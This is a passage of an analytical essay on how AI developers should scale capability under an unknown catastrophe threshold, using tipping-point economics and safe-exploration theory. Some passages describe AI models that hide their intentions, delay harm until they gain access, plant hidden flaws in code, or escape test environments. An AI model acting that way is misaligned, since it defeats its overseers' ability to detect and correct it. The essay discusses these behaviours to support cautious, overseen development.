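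Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer knows that levels up to 0.5 are safe, so the threshold must be between 0.5 and 1. A step to 0.7 is safe if the threshold is above 0.7, so the chance of surviving is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. If the developer stops at 0.6 on the way, it has an 80% chance of surviving the first step and then a 75% chance of surviving the second, so its chance of surviving both is still 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%.

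Surviving the step to 0.6 rules out thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6. It does not change the relative chances of the remaining values, so a threshold near 0.65 is still as likely as one near 0.95. The average distance to the threshold has fallen from 0.25 to 0.20, and each further step of the same size is more dangerous than the last.

| Step | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20% |
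| 0.6 to 0.7 | 25% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100% |

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, make the same assumption about the temperature at which the climate might tip into a new state. In their model too, every safe rise in temperature makes the next equal rise riskier. Under this assumption, a developer would be wrong to take a run of successes as a sign that the threshold is far away, because each success makes the next step of the same size more dangerous.

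The pattern depends on what the developer believed at the start. If it has no idea of the scale of the threshold, it might give every doubling of the level a 20% chance of crossing, with no upper limit. The step from 1 to 2 then has a 20% risk, the step from 2 to 3 has 12%, and the step from 3 to 4 has 9%. Success makes the next equal step safer here, but only because of the initial belief, since the developer has learned nothing from the steps except that it survived them. Splitting a step into smaller ones still leaves the total risk unchanged.

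### The one-step rule

Suppose now that the payoff equals the level the developer finally reaches, and that crossing the threshold loses everything. From a safe level *s*, moving to a higher level *x* has an expected payoff of

*x* × (1 − *x*) / (1 − *s*).

The starting level appears only in the denominator, so it does not affect which *x* is best. The product *x*(1 − *x*) is largest at 0.5. A developer below 0.5 should therefore move to 0.5 once and stay there, and one at or above 0.5 should never move.

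| Safe level | Best choice | Chance of surviving | Expected payoff | Payoff from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | move to 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | move to 0.5 | 83% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | stay | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | stay | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

From 0.5, a move to 0.6 would be worth 0.48 and a move to 0.7 only 0.42.

A developer moving from 0.2 to 0.5 gains nothing by pausing at 0.35 to reconsider. Short of catastrophe, all it could learn there is that it has survived, and it can decide in advance what to do in that case. The pause is harmless in this example, but in Diekert's model the payoff comes in every period and people prefer to have it sooner, so pausing is a pure loss. He proves that the best plan is a single step at the start or none at all. If a step isn't worth taking today, it won't be worth taking next year, because nobody will have learned anything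 in the meantime.

Under the rule, a more valuable safe position also justifies less risk. A small step of 0.01 gains at most 0.01. From a safe level of 0.2, it has a 1.25% chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of 0.0025. From 0.6, it has a 2.5% chance of losing 0.6, an expected loss of 0.015, which is more than the gain. Both the chance of crossing and the amount at stake have risen, but the larger stake would eventually make the step not worth taking even if the chance stayed the same. Diekert finds that the best step shrinks as the safe level rises. On this reasoning, a company that already earns a lot from a safe model should be more cautious than a newcomer with little to lose.

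### When small steps pay

The one-step rule fails if it matters how far the developer overshoots. A step from 0.5 to 0.7 has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold, with an average overshoot of 0.1 if it does. Ten steps of 0.02 have the same 40% chance of crossing, but the average overshoot is only 0.01, provided the developer notices the crossing at once and stops. Diekert finds that repeated steps are optimal only if the loss grows steeply enough with the overshoot. The loss could grow that steeply if an AI system barely able to escape is much easier to contain than one far above the threshold, but not if a system's first success is fatal to everyone.

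*Learning and Capacity Expansion under Demand Uncertainty* (Rob, 1991) studies firms entering a new market of unknown size. Later entrants can see how profitable the earlier ones are, and entry is gradual and slows over time. Diekert explains that it is better to expand in small steps because building far more capacity than the market needs is very costly, while building too little several times costs little.

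Small steps can also result from practical limits. Lemoine and Traeger (2014) found in *Watch Your Step* that learning about a climate threshold happens over many periods. Diekert gives two reasons: damage is worse the further the world overshoots, and an economy cannot replace its machinery quickly. A limit on the size of each step forces people to take several, even if they would prefer one.

Delays between action and effect also change the best path. In a version of the earlier Lemoine and Traeger model with no lag between emissions and warming, the best policy kept the temperature at the edge of the explored range for most of a century. With a realistic lag, steering so exactly was no longer worthwhile. AI developers have a similar difficulty, because they can't choose in advance exactly how capable a training run will make a model.

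The most important exception is a graded warning, a sign that gets stronger as the developer nears the threshold. SafeOpt's small steps depend on this kind of warning, since each trial measures a safety margin as well as showing survival. Suppose a warning always appears when the threshold is less than 0.1 away. A developer at 0.5 can then advance 0.1 at a time until the warning appears, without ever crossing the threshold. It ends up at 0.7 on average, whereas a developer without warnings should stay at 0.5.

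An unreliable warning system is still useful, but it leads the developer to take risks it would otherwise avoid. If the warning appears in only half of the cases where it should, a step from 0.5 to 0.6 carries an 11% risk when no warning has appeared, rather than 20%. The step is now worth 0.53, so the developer should take it despite the 11% chance of losing everything. If the developer were wrong about the system and it never gave warnings, the risk would still be 20% and the step would be a mistake. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this tension between better information and riskier behaviour. An earlier version, *Balancing the Risk of Tipping* (2024), finds that people with a warning system take more cautious early steps and greater risks later if no warning comes.

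### Several users of one threshold

Diekert's paper is mainly about groups whose members share a threshold. Each member gets the whole benefit of its own extra use, but a collapse hurts everyone, so members tend to take too much risk. But everyone also learns from a successful step that the new level is safe, and a member that ignores this benefit to others has less reason to take the step. In Diekert's worked example, the incentive to take too much risk outweighs this effect.

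His formulas give the following results when the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each user's benefit rises with the square root of its use, and users value next period's benefit at 80% of this period's. He chose this low figure to make the effect easy to see.

| Safe level | A single owner goes to | Chance of collapse | Ten users go to | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
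| 0.1 | 0.41 | 34% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 13% | 0.92 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |

The ten users still move only once. If they survive the move from 0.5 to 0.75, none of them has a reason to go further as long as the others stay where they are. At 0.65 they do not move at all, so fear of collapse leads them to the same restraint a single owner would choose, without an enforced agreement.

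This restraint depends on trust, because there is always another equilibrium in which everyone expects the others to take all they can and therefore does the same. But in the example with ten users, caution was the better choice over a wide range of safe levels, even for a user who saw a 50% chance that all the others would take all they could.

The comparison with AI companies is loose, because in Diekert's model the users' total consumption crosses the threshold, while a single company's most capable system could cross a danger threshold alone. But AI companies also keep most of the gains from scaling and share the risk of catastrophe with everyone else. They may need a binding agreement most early on, when the models they know to be safe are not yet worth much. Later, assurance that rivals have also stopped scaling might be enough.

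### Harm that has not appeared yet

The discussion so far has assumed that catastrophe follows immediately when a step crosses the threshold. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, allow for a delay. They compare it to skating on thin ice. The first crack appears some time before the ice breaks, and a skater who turns back in between will be closer to the shore when the ice breaks. Unlike the skater, the decision-maker in their model cannot see the crack.

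Surviving a step therefore no longer proves that it was safe. Liski and Salanié call the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe the legacy of the past. If a step had a probability *p* of triggering harm, and the harm takes *m* months to appear on average, the legacy after *t* quiet months is

*p*e^(−*t*/*m*) / (*p*e^(−*t*/*m*) + 1 − *p*).

The formula assumes that harm under way is equally likely to appear in any month. For a step with a 20% chance of having triggered harm, it gives the following.

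| Quiet months since the step | Legacy if the mean delay is 1 month | 6 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 8% | 16% |
| 12 | under 0.1% | 3% | 13% |
| 24 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 8% |

A developer that reached a level two years ago can therefore be fairly confident that it is safe, while one that reached the same level last week can't. Taking small steps in quick succession also helps little. If harm takes six months to appear and a developer takes a step every month, the developer will typically be several steps past the threshold before it finds out. The doctors who tested TGN1412 made the same mistake when they dosed six men before the first could show a reaction.

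How a developer should respond to the legacy depends on whether retreating would reduce the harm. Liski and Salanié compare *Q*ᴱ, the level at which the developer would stop exploring if it knew that no catastrophe was under way, with *Q*ᴰ, the level it would aim for if it knew that one was under way.

Their first theorem covers cases where *Q*ᴰ is higher because retreating would do little good. A developer that starts below both levels should keep advancing, then stop for good somewhere between them. A greater legacy goes with a higher stopping point, because the benefits of advancing continue until the catastrophe happens, whereas the added risk matters only if no catastrophe is already on its way. The more likely it is that a catastrophe is already on its way, the less the added risk counts. Liski and Salanié call this rational fatalism.

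The second theorem covers cases where *Q*ᴱ is higher because the harm depends heavily on the level when it strikes. If the legacy is large, the developer should retreat first, then advance again as quiet months pass and the legacy fades, possibly to levels it has never tried. In the long run it settles at *Q*ᴱ or the highest level it has already tried, whichever is higher, regardless of the initial legacy. In a simulated pandemic that might overwhelm the health system, the best policy was a complete lockdown followed by a gradual reopening, until infections returned to their initial level. The lockdown lasted longer when the initial legacy was larger.

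An AI developer might do the same with its agents' access to outside systems. Suppose a month of wide access is worth 1, and a catastrophe already under way would do 50 more harm if it broke out during that access. With a mean delay of six months, such a catastrophe has a 15% chance of breaking out in any month. If the legacy, the chance that a catastrophe is already under way, is 20%, a month of access adds 0.2 × 0.15 × 50 = 1.5 to the expected harm. That is more than the access is worth, so the developer should restrict it. After four quiet months, the legacy falls to 11% and the added harm to 0.9, so the developer should restore access. If a catastrophe would do only 5 more harm under wide access, the developer should never restrict access.

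Diekert also considers delay, but concludes that people should still take one step at the start or none. His result differs because a collapse in his model is total, no matter how far people retreat after triggering it. His case therefore resembles the first theorem, where a developer that has stopped has no reason to resume.

### Which model fits AI

The case for small steps in AI depends on whether warning signs grow before serious harm, and on how quickly harm shows.

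The classical warning sign of a nearby tipping point is slower recovery from small disturbances. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, reports strong evidence for the classical signs in shallow lakes but weak and inconsistent evidence in coral reefs, which tip in a different way. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) shows that such signs can become less reliable when change accelerates, because extrapolating from the past is no longer safe. This is a reason for caution in AI, where capability can rise quickly from one model to the next.

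Some dangerous AI abilities give graded warnings. In cybersecurity, models complete longer and longer tasks well before they can break into a hardened network, so small steps are worth taking. For a model that hides its abilities or intentions, the warnings may stop when they matter most. A developer worried about that danger learns little from each step except that it has survived, so small steps alone don't make the developer any safer.

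Delays also vary by type of harm. An agent that breaks out of a test environment may do damage within hours, although even the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 took time to be discovered. Other harms could take months or years to appear, such as an attack that uses stolen weights, a hidden flaw that a model wrote into its developer's software, or a bad tendency passed on to a later model through training data. The unknown-threshold model without delay is too optimistic about these slower harms, because it treats every level the developer has survived as safe.

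A developer has to wait a little over three times the mean delay to reduce the legacy of a step from 20% to 1%. That is about three weeks if harm takes a week to appear on average, but 19 months if it takes six months, and few companies would wait that long between steps.

Even a long wait may not be enough if a model is deliberately delaying harm. Liski and Salanié's formula assumes that pending harm is as likely to appear this month as next, but a model that is concealing its aims might act only when it has more access or expects to succeed. If half of the 20% risk is of this kind, the legacy never falls below 11%, however many months pass without harm. Only other kinds of evidence, such as from inspecting the model or the code it has written, could lower it further.

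## Can any learner avoid every irreversible mistake?

A developer that tries one level after another is learning by trial and error, and near the danger threshold some errors are permanent. Computer scientists call this problem safe exploration when they study it in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which actions bring reward by trying them. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, a 2026 paper, defines it strictly, requiring every policy the agent follows during learning to be safe, including the final one.

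The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each action. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

A Markov decision process is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Most methods with a proven guarantee of good learning assume this, because it lets the agent try everything and still recover. The assumption fails for a helicopter that has crashed and for AI developers, who cannot recover stolen weights.

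### Keeping a way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) require the agent to keep a way back to a chosen home state. They suppose that someone may recall the agent at any moment, and they call a policy δ-safe if the agent could then get home with a probability of at least δ. In one of their examples, an agent can drop from any height but can climb only one level at a time. An unseen square could have any of five equally likely heights, and one of them would leave the agent unable to return if it made a particular move. The move is 80% safe, so an agent with δ set at 100% stays where it is.

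The agent needs a single plan that will get it home despite its uncertainty. Suppose it knows that one of two paths leads home and the other is a dead end, but not which is which. It knows a way back exists but has only an even chance of taking it. Similarly, a developer with two shutdown procedures, each suited to a different kind of failure, is safe only if it can tell in time which failure has occurred.

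Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Every policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, but the condition also rules out some δ-safe policies. In the example above, the stricter condition doubles the estimated risk from 20% to 40%.

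In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The test measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. With the requirement set at 100%, safe exploration was impossible. Even a 98% requirement is loose when failure would be catastrophic, because it applies to each step separately. If a 2% risk arose independently at 50 steps, the chance of at least one failure would be 64%.

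*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to agents that have to travel between settings. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, sends the agent to a new state only if that state is safe and reachable and the agent can return from it through other safe states. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted chance of failure, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy.

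On a smaller patch of Mars, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area. A version that ignored the need to return soon got stuck, and one that ignored the safety limit drove over the edge of a crater. (The experiment used β = 2, so the proof did not cover it.)

The proof assumes a known safe start, a limit on how fast safety changes between states, and moves whose results are known. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) allows random outcomes, but the agent must still start in a set of states where it always has a safe action. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that exploration ends after a finite number of steps with a policy that is nearly optimal among those that stay in the safe region, which excludes any better option on the far side of an unsafe region.

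### Why trying everything is fatal

An agent that insists on finding the best option anywhere faces a much worse prospect. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are "strongly asymptotically optimal". Let *V*(*h*ₜ) be the reward the agent can expect after its history up to time *t*, with later rewards discounted, and let *B*(*h*ₜ) be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

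*B*(*h*ₜ) − *V*(*h*ₜ) → 0 as *t* → ∞

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This seems a modest demand, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent caught in a permanent trap meets it easily, since no policy could do better from there.

The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings nearly maximal rewards forever. The proof has two steps.

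1. The agent must try everything. Suppose it tries some plan only a finite number of times, although the situation that allows the plan keeps recurring. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more try would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent would miss those rewards, so it would not be optimal in that environment. To be optimal in all of them, it has to try every computable plan again and again.
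2. If one of those plans has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero. With ε at 1%, the agent has a 63% chance of destruction after 100 tries and 99% after 500.

The agent can avoid destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with any fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent acting in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time.

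The theorem does not specify when the destruction will happen, so it does not show that a test campaign of limited length will end in disaster. It also doesn't apply to a developer that will accept a good system without a guarantee of finding the best one.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler problem that arises on the first move. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. If the agent also has a safe third option, it can avoid disaster by always choosing that, but it then gives up the chance of the high reward.

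Likewise, a developer without outside knowledge can avoid every potentially fatal trial only by giving up any guarantee of finding the best option. In the worked example, holding forever is perfectly safe but misses a gain of 10 in 80% of cases.

### When it is reasonable to stop exploring

An agent that maximises expected reward may accept this loss. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always yields a reward of 0.5. Another yields 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. The agent values each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's.

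Trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent stops. It may miss a better reward forever, but stopping is the right decision given its evidence.

Whether such an agent stops before doing something fatal depends on its initial beliefs. If those beliefs make a fatal action look promising, the agent may take it before stopping.

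### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to leave exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

In a test on a small grid with permanent traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own, it may still generalise badly and destroy itself.

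*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves a guarantee that also covers the agent's own actions. The action at each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

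Their main assumption, local generalization, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's choice there. For any other situation *x*′,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × |*x* − *x*′|.

This is not enough if the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated. The right action might change so often between situations that an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them. If each guess carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, 5,000 guesses leave less than a 1% chance of avoiding one. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

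The guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's rule to belong to a known family that could be learned from examples if mistakes were harmless. The agent weights the possible rules by how well they predict the mentor's answers, and sometimes asks the mentor at randomly chosen times to improve the weights. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action the agent is about to take. The weighting limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

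As the planned run gets longer, the agent's chance of survival approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps in which the agent asks for help approaches zero. The agent achieves this by applying a stricter standard of familiarity in longer runs. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance may approach 5% too.

### Follow-up work

The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends the result to Markov decision processes with irreversible moves, where the agent also has to earn reward. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while its need for help declines. The decline is slow when situations differ in many ways. If they vary along *n* dimensions, the upper bound on the share of steps in which the agent asks for help shrinks as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, the bound over a million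 steps is 3% with one dimension and 53% with ten. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is wary of anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −*L* is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and much to lose. If its expected value falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over. With *L* at 1,000, a 0.2% chance of getting −1,000 from then on is enough for a mentor to take over. Mentors also take over at random, but less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

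Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that it will not be the first to cause any sufficiently simple event, meaning one that a short program could detect from the record of the agent's actions and observations. A large file transfer to an unknown server might count as simple in this sense, but a user learning enough to make a weapon probably would not.

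### Learning without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act. Declining gives a reward of 0 and no information, while acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on the possible loss. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that the reward for acting changes at a limited rate as situations become less like that one. It can learn when to act by acting only where the possible loss is tolerable, as long as enough situations are fairly familiar.

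If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to start. At a distance *d* from familiar situations, acting might yield 1 every time or 1 − *Ld* every time, and the agent can find out which only by acting. If *L* is 1 and *d* is 100, the first trial either gains 1 or loses 99. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should never act in such a case.

### Who could advise a developer near the threshold?

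A mentor can give safe advice without having seen a system above the danger threshold because, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out, their mentors only have to know one safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. Security engineers can recommend disconnecting a test environment or stopping a run without knowing exactly what the model can do. But a developer whose mentor always recommends holding will learn only to hold. Mentee beat its mentor by making better use of the rewards in the grid, but it still relied on the mentor to explore. A developer could similarly get more out of settings that experts consider safe, but would not learn from this what happens outside those settings.

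Local generalization is also doubtful at a threshold. If "continue the test" is safe advice at a capability level of 5.0 and certain to cause a catastrophe at 5.1, *L* must be at least 10, and if the change is discontinuous, no value of *L* is high enough. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, where the risk of cancer rises abruptly once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres. They answer that a better description of the spots would not treat 3 and 3.1 millimetres as similar. A developer could describe AI systems that way only if it already knew roughly where the threshold was.

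For a danger that people can survive, the best mentor may be another developer that has already faced it. OpenAI concluded in 2026 that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level of cyber capability, so what it learned from testing Astra could guide the next company to approach that level. OpenAI had no earlier developer to learn from. If a system's first serious failure would kill everyone, nobody could ever have the experience needed to be a mentor.

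Smaller models can provide some of the missing knowledge if the larger system resembles them in relevant ways. Ebtekar and Cohen also allow a trusted AI system to act as mentor. But a weaker model that developers already trust has no more experience above the threshold than they do, and a model strong enough to have that experience would itself need to be tested first.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

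## Does knowledge come from scaling or from waiting?

A developer with no experienced mentor can learn by scaling a little and observing the results, or by waiting while research on existing systems continues. Economists have built several models of how quickly society should adopt a risky technology such as AI. They reach conflicting conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from. Most of the models concern how widely people use AI, not how capable the largest system is, but the same reasoning applies to both.

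### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The damage is greater the more advanced the technology has become.

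The chance that a disaster is coming falls with each year that passes without one, by the same formula that Liski and Salanié use for harm already under way. The formula does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so society learns as much by waiting as by adopting, and the only loss from waiting is the forgone output. A sector should adopt once its extra output exceeds the expected loss from being locked in, and the sectors with the least to lose should adopt first.

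In their numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, the average delay before it arrives is 20 years, and half of the sectors using the technology would be locked in. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. Their formula gives these shares of sectors that should have switched.

| Years without disaster | Chance that one is coming | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
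|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0 | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption is slow at first and speeds up only when a disaster is unlikely. The faster-growing technology starts slightly earlier but takes almost 60 years to reach every sector, compared with about 40 for the slower-growing one, because the damage it could do also grows faster. Private firms would adopt sooner because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk falls.

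They acknowledge that early adoption might itself add to the risk or help people learn, in which case trying the technology in a few sectors could make sense. Their assumption is also doubtful near a danger threshold, because years without incident at one level of capability provide no evidence about higher levels.

### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using AI. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

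Suppose full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 60 per period. AI has an 18% chance of being harmful, and a planner values the second period at 90% of the first. In the first period alone, adoption has an expected value of 10 − 0.18 × 60 = −0.8, so a planner who ignored learning would reject it.

Full adoption also reveals whether AI is harmful. If the planner can reverse adoption, full adoption is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 0.82 × 10 = 6.6, and the planner should adopt everywhere at once. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is worth −1.5. The planner should then adopt AI in a little under half of the economy, which is worth 0.9 and gives the planner an almost even chance of discovering any harm before the rest adopts it.

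Gans calls the kind of learning Acemoglu and Lensman describe "lab learning" and agrees that it favours delay, especially if adoption is hard to reverse. Capability tests can also provide lab learning, as long as containment holds. Some economists class a 2023 model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles as learning from use, but Gans points out that it relies on beta testing, which yields information before general adoption.

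His case for speed is strongest for the harms he mainly has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. In his model, adopting AI in a tenth of the economy does a tenth of the damage, but this assumption may fail near a danger threshold.

### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from scaling and from waiting. The technology's level at time *t*, ℓₜ, can rise but never fall. The technology is either good (θ = 1) or bad (θ = 0). Society's payoff in each period, *v*(θ, ℓ), rises with the level if the technology is good and falls if it is bad. Evidence about θ builds up both as the level rises and as time passes. Level and time can interact, since a side effect may appear only after a technology has been at a high level for some time.

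A firm chooses the level, and a regulator can tax it or forbid certain levels. The firm's payoff is *g*(*v*), where *g* is convex, meaning that the firm gets a larger share of the gains than of the losses. The firm may know more than the regulator, who does not know what the firm knows or how convex *g* is.

The regulator begins by working out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence. It maximises

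E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ *v*(θ, ℓₜ)], with ℓₜ ≥ ℓₜ₋₁,

where β is the weight it gives each period relative to the one before. If the solution is ℓ̄ₜ, the speed limit lets the firm choose any level up to ℓ̄ₜ and forbids anything higher. In period *t*, the firm can therefore raise the level by at most ℓ̄ₜ − ℓₜ₋₁. The limit depends on the evidence so far, so it might stay flat for years after bad results and rise quickly after good ones.

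Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee. For any policy φ, consider the firm for which society does worst, given what that firm might know, *F*, and what it might want, *U*. The speed limit achieves

max over φ of min over (*F*, *U*) of E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ *v*(θ, ℓₜ)].

The argument has two parts:

1. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by controlling the technology directly, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.
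2. The speed limit never does worse than direct control. A firm that goes up to the limit does what the regulator would have done. A firm that stays below it has a reason for caution, and because the firm cares less about harm than society does, a reason strong enough for the firm is also strong enough for society.

For example, suppose society and the firm each gain 10 from a step if the technology is good, but society loses 60 and the firm loses 20 if it is bad. Society should refuse the step if the chance of harm is above 14%, but the firm refuses only above 33%. Society is therefore better off whenever the firm chooses to stop. But if the firm privately puts the chance at 25%, it will take any step the limit allows, even though society would refuse if it knew the firm's estimate.

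In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the number of possible levels is finite, the speed limit is the only policy that both provides the guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to change the policy later. Other policies can match the guarantee, for instance by rewarding the firm for going all the way up to the limit. But the regulator would later want to withdraw the reward, because without it the firm would stop earlier when it had bad news.

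"Worst case" here refers to the firm, not the technology. If the regulator's own evidence leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe and the expected gains outweigh it, the limit rises, and catastrophe still happens 5% of the time. The regulator also has to measure the level, know how much evidence each step or month is likely to yield, and enforce the limit. The model has only one firm. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how strict the limit should be and who should set it.

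In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider that call premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in a version of their paper dated 2 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

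### What waiting costs

A developer that holds also gives up the benefits of a more capable system. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares those benefits with the risk of extinction. AI raises consumption by a proportion *g* each year, but each year of using it also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) < *g*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*).

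Here *u* is the utility of consumption *c*, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so *v* is roughly 6.

Suppose *g* is 10%. If δ is 1%, the yearly loss is 6% and society should continue. If δ is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should stop at once. Even in the first case, society should eventually stop, because extra consumption adds less to people's lives as they get richer, so *v* rises. It should stop when *v* reaches 10, and how soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, γ.

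| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Jones says he made up the values of δ, but the table is still useful because it shows how much the results depend on γ, which economists cannot measure precisely either.

Longer lives would justify more risk than greater wealth would. In a second version of the model, where the risk comes all at once and γ is 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% even for infinite consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 29%.

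Neither version includes learning, because in both the risk is already known and waiting does not lower it. Jones notes that safety research could make delay worthwhile until the risk stopped falling, after which his calculation would apply. He also counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse and would therefore accept less risk.

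### Moving fast, then pausing

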